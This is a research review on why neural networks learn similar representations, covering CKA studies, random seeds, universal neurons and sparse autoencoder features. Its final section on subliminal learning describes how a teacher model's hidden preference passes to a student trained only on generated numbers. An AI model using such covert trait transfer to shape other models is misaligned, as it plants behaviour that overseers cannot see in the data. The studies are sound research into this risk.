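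Models trained on different documents can still agree. Hartmann and colleagues matched word vectors from two non-overlapping samples of Wikipedia almost perfectly, but the match could still reflect how Wikipedia's editors write. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* replies that language models also agree with vision models, whose training data hardly overlap with text. This is a good reply, but it covers only the weaker agreement between text and vision models. Text models agree with each other much more closely, and shared text could explain that closer agreement.

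Shared design is another possible cause. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. It attributes the agreement that remains after training to shared architecture and data statistics. The comparison doesn't establish this, because an untrained network can pass on similarities already present in its input, such as two texts sharing many words. Training could replace this agreement about wording with agreement about meaning, even while the score falls. The chance level of CKA can also differ between trained and untrained models.

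*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found higher CKA among three models that read text from left to right than between any of them and FLAN-T5's encoder, which reads in both directions. mKNN did not separate the two groups. Because the comparison included only one encoder, the difference could also come from something else about FLAN-T5, such as its training objective.

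*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) covers 23 language models and reports that pairs from the same family tended to have higher CKA. Members of a family usually share their data, design and training methods, so comparing finished models can't show which of these accounts for the similarity.

### Changing the training text

Li and colleagues trained pairs of networks on datasets that shared a chosen proportion of examples, with the rest unique to each network. They tested image classifiers, image autoencoders and small language models trained on Shakespeare or simple stories. In nearly every case, CKA rose with the proportion of shared examples. Shared examples can therefore make models more alike. But even networks with no examples in common learned from the same kind of material, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of sharing a source.

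They also changed the task without changing the data. Each picture in a new dataset had a shape, a digit and a colour. One network might learn to name the shape and digit while the other learned to name the digit and colour from the same pictures. Networks whose tasks overlapped more had more similar representations, which supports the multitask argument of Huh and colleagues. Overlap in both data and task had the strongest effect.

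The best test of the shared-document explanation uses models trained on different languages. Zhou and colleagues compared single-language models with separate vocabularies and training texts, and found that their hidden states matched well on translated sentences. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the other languages' texts. The researchers also found a match between English and each of Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic, with CKA 0.39 to 0.58 higher for real translations than for shuffled ones.

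They then moved a rotated hidden state from the English model into the German one as it processed a question about a capital city. In most cases, the German model's prediction changed to the English model's answer. The pattern held for five unrelated target languages. One of their measures is lenient because it counts any swap that raises the probability of the English model's answer as a success. Even so, this is important evidence that models can use each other's states without being trained on the same documents.

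This comparison across languages doesn't rule out every form of shared input, because texts in different languages can report the same events or be translations of each other. The agreement also depended on grammar. Across the 36 language pairs, CKA had a correlation of −0.64 with the difference in syntax between the languages and −0.43 with the models' average prediction error. The strength of the correlation with syntax suggests that the agreement doesn't come only from the world the texts describe.

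*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) explains this by treating languages as layers of rules, with the upper layers shared and the lower ones specific to each language. The theory predicts that similarity between languages will peak in a network's middle layers, as it does for English and Polish in OLMo-3-7B.

Any effect of data also has to exceed the ordinary variation between training runs. *Double Trouble* (2026) builds this into its measure by comparing an English-only model with a bilingual one and subtracting a reference value:

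Δ = disagreement(English-only, bilingual) − average disagreement(English-only, English-only)

The second term comes from English-only models that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting weights and other random choices. The paper reports that learning a second language affects how a model represents English.

### Changing the objective and data of vision models

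Vision models allow more varied comparisons than language models because their training objectives differ more. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. They calculated CKA for every pair of models on each dataset, then checked whether the pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. The average correlation was 0.756, so the choice of test images matters but usually doesn't overturn the ranking of pairs.

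The training objective affected this consistency more than architecture or model size did. Models trained on images without labels were the most consistent, while models trained on images and text together had the most similar representations. However, the effects of objective and data are hard to separate here, because all the models trained on the largest datasets used images and text, and all those trained on ImageNet-21k used labels.

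Ciernik and colleagues also found that the link between representational similarity and accuracy depends on the dataset. On datasets about a single subject, such as flowers, the accurate models all had similar representations. On ImageNet, which covers many subjects, many pairs of accurate models had low CKA.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) separated the possible causes more carefully in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 models and reduced each model's similarities between the photographs to 50 dimensions. A dimension might group pictures of animals, for example, or of red things. They then matched the dimensions between models and measured how consistently each one recurred, on a calibrated scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect recurrence.

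The scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on the same model gave a typical maximum of 0.84, so even the most widespread dimensions recurred only partly. The next table lists the main comparisons.

| What varied | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (64 models) | ImageNet labels and images | No significant difference |
| Task (23 models) | Architecture and images | Clear difference, with object and scene recognition highest |
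| ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k (12 models) | Architecture family | No significant difference |
| Web dataset (7 CLIP models) | Architecture and objective | Less variation than among random sets of seven models |

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains the recurring dimensions, but some of their groups are too small to rule out moderate effects, and the seven CLIP datasets all came from the web. A more extreme change in training data lowered the score to 0.056 for a network trained only on faces, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for similar networks trained on varied objects.

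Recurrence was almost uncorrelated with model size (0.08) and ImageNet accuracy (−0.04), which counts against the claim that agreement grows with ability. The recurring dimensions mostly reflected categories that people recognize, and models with more of them better predicted both human similarity judgements and activity in monkeys' visual cortex. But the dimensions specific to one model contributed just as much to its overall geometry, so vision models can share many categories and still arrange pictures differently.

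### Changing only the random seed

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared individual neurons across five GPT-2 models with the same design and training text but different random seeds. Each neuron produces a single number for every token.

For each neuron, they searched the other four models for the one whose activity correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. They then repeated the search after randomly mixing each model's neurons together, and subtracted the second result from the first:

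excess correlation = average best match − average best match after mixing

They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5, though they note that no threshold is clearly right. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one medium-sized GPT-2 model qualified (about 1.3%), compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in the small GPT-2.

The neurons that did recur usually had a clear role. Some responded to a particular letter of the alphabet, others to medical text or to a comma in the previous token. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that removing such neurons made the models' predictions significantly worse.

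Two networks can have the same geometry even if they share few neurons. Suppose one network has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, x and y, and another has (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. The second pair is a rotation of the first, so all distances between items are the same and CKA is 1, but no correlation between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other exceeds 0.71. With 1,024 such neurons, a rotation can spread each one so evenly that no correlation exceeds 1/√1,024, or about 0.03.

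The result does contradict Trask's claim that networks converge on "the same neurons". Even models with the same design and training text had few individual neurons in common.

Measures of overall structure vary much less between seeds. *Logic Before Language* (2026) calculated CKA between the layers within each model and found that the resulting patterns correlated above 0.99 between seeds. The layers therefore relate to each other in almost the same way in each run, but the runs may still arrange texts differently. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained language models of five sizes with ten seeds each and found training largely stable, with some exceptions.

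In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that the PolyPythia models meant to vary only in their starting weights had not used different seeds for those weights. The researchers had to train replacements.

### Comparing features instead of neurons

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each vector as a combination of a few learned features, allow a different comparison. Researchers hope each feature will represent one recognizable concept, whereas a neuron often responds to several unrelated ones.

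Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same vectors from the same language model, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the autoencoders shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model's vectors, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

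The overlap was smaller for autoencoders with more features, and it increased with more training. Another type of autoencoder also gave more consistent features. Many of the unmatched features still had a clear meaning, so they weren't simply noise.

This result reflects differences between the autoencoders rather than the language models, because most features had no counterpart even though the input vectors were identical. So if a feature found in one language model is missing from another, the two models may still represent the concept in the same way.

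Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the features that match across language models are also arranged the same way. They paired features that were active on the same words, then compared the positions of the features' vectors in the two models using RSA and SVCCA. SVCCA keeps each space's main directions and finds the best linear match between them.

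For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both scores are far above chance. SVCCA ignores stretching, so its high score means a linear map can connect the models' main directions. The low RSA means the distances between features rank quite differently in the two models.

The results also varied by subject. In two Pythia models, features for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. In two Gemma models, the score for countries was 0.39, which was not significantly higher than the shuffled score of 0.17.

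Selecting features probably raises these scores. Lan and colleagues usually kept only 10% to 30% of the feature pairs, after removing pairs for punctuation and pairs whose most active words had no keyword in common. They also compared only models that split text into the same tokens, and most of the model pairs came from a single family. The study is good evidence that related models arrange some matching features similarly, but it doesn't cover either model's whole space.

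### Models with the same ancestor

Some models, such as GTE, Stella and E5, have embeddings that match without translation because they descend from the same network. Subliminal learning also depends strongly on shared ancestry. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the numbers and train a second model, the student, on them. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

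Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but largely not otherwise. A simplified version of their argument explains why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the base model's by a small change, Δ. Its outputs then change by about JΔ, where the table J records how each output depends on each weight. A student that starts from the base model and takes one step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs changes its weights by

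ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with the teacher's change is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any data therefore tends to move the student's weights in the teacher's direction. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a single steering vector that the student learns from the teacher. Adding this vector makes a model favour the animal and slightly changes which numbers that particular model produces. Adding OLMo's steering vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers generated by Qwen. This would explain why a different model can't easily pick up the preference.

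*Beyond Owls* (2026) also found no transfer between different base models. A Qwen teacher had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, and another copy of Qwen got better at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A Nemotron model trained on such answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

Tang and colleagues show that subliminal learning does not require shared starting weights, although *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it does. They taught small Pythia and OLMo models to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers those models generated, and compared each student with controls trained on ordinary numbers. The table gives the share of students whose preference exceeded every control's, and the median increase among those students.

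| Teacher and student | Above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
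| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect exceeded chance in every row, but was much stronger within one model than between different models. With the same starting weights, changing only the order of the training data cut the median increase for Pythia from 35.3 to 6.0 points. The medians exclude students that did not beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect between different models.

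The experiments are sensitive to their settings, which may explain some of the earlier failures. Nief and colleagues found that the effect often disappeared when the instructions at the start of a conversation changed between training and testing. They also found no effect when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small added set, although Tang and colleagues did find one.

Subliminal learning provides only limited evidence about geometry. If two networks differed only by a rotation of their hidden states, plain gradient descent would change both in corresponding ways, and a preference should pass between them as easily as within one model. The sharp drop in transfer between separately trained models suggests that they differ by more than a rotation. But the preference changes the numbers only slightly, so the relevant differences could lie in directions that have little effect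 on CKA or on the recall of facts.

The transfer between different models also suggests that they share some structure that has nothing to do with the world. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only their frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained within Pythia models and 5% to 36% within OLMo models. Bears have no real connection to particular numbers, so if two models associate them in the same way, the cause is more likely to be similar text, tokens or design.
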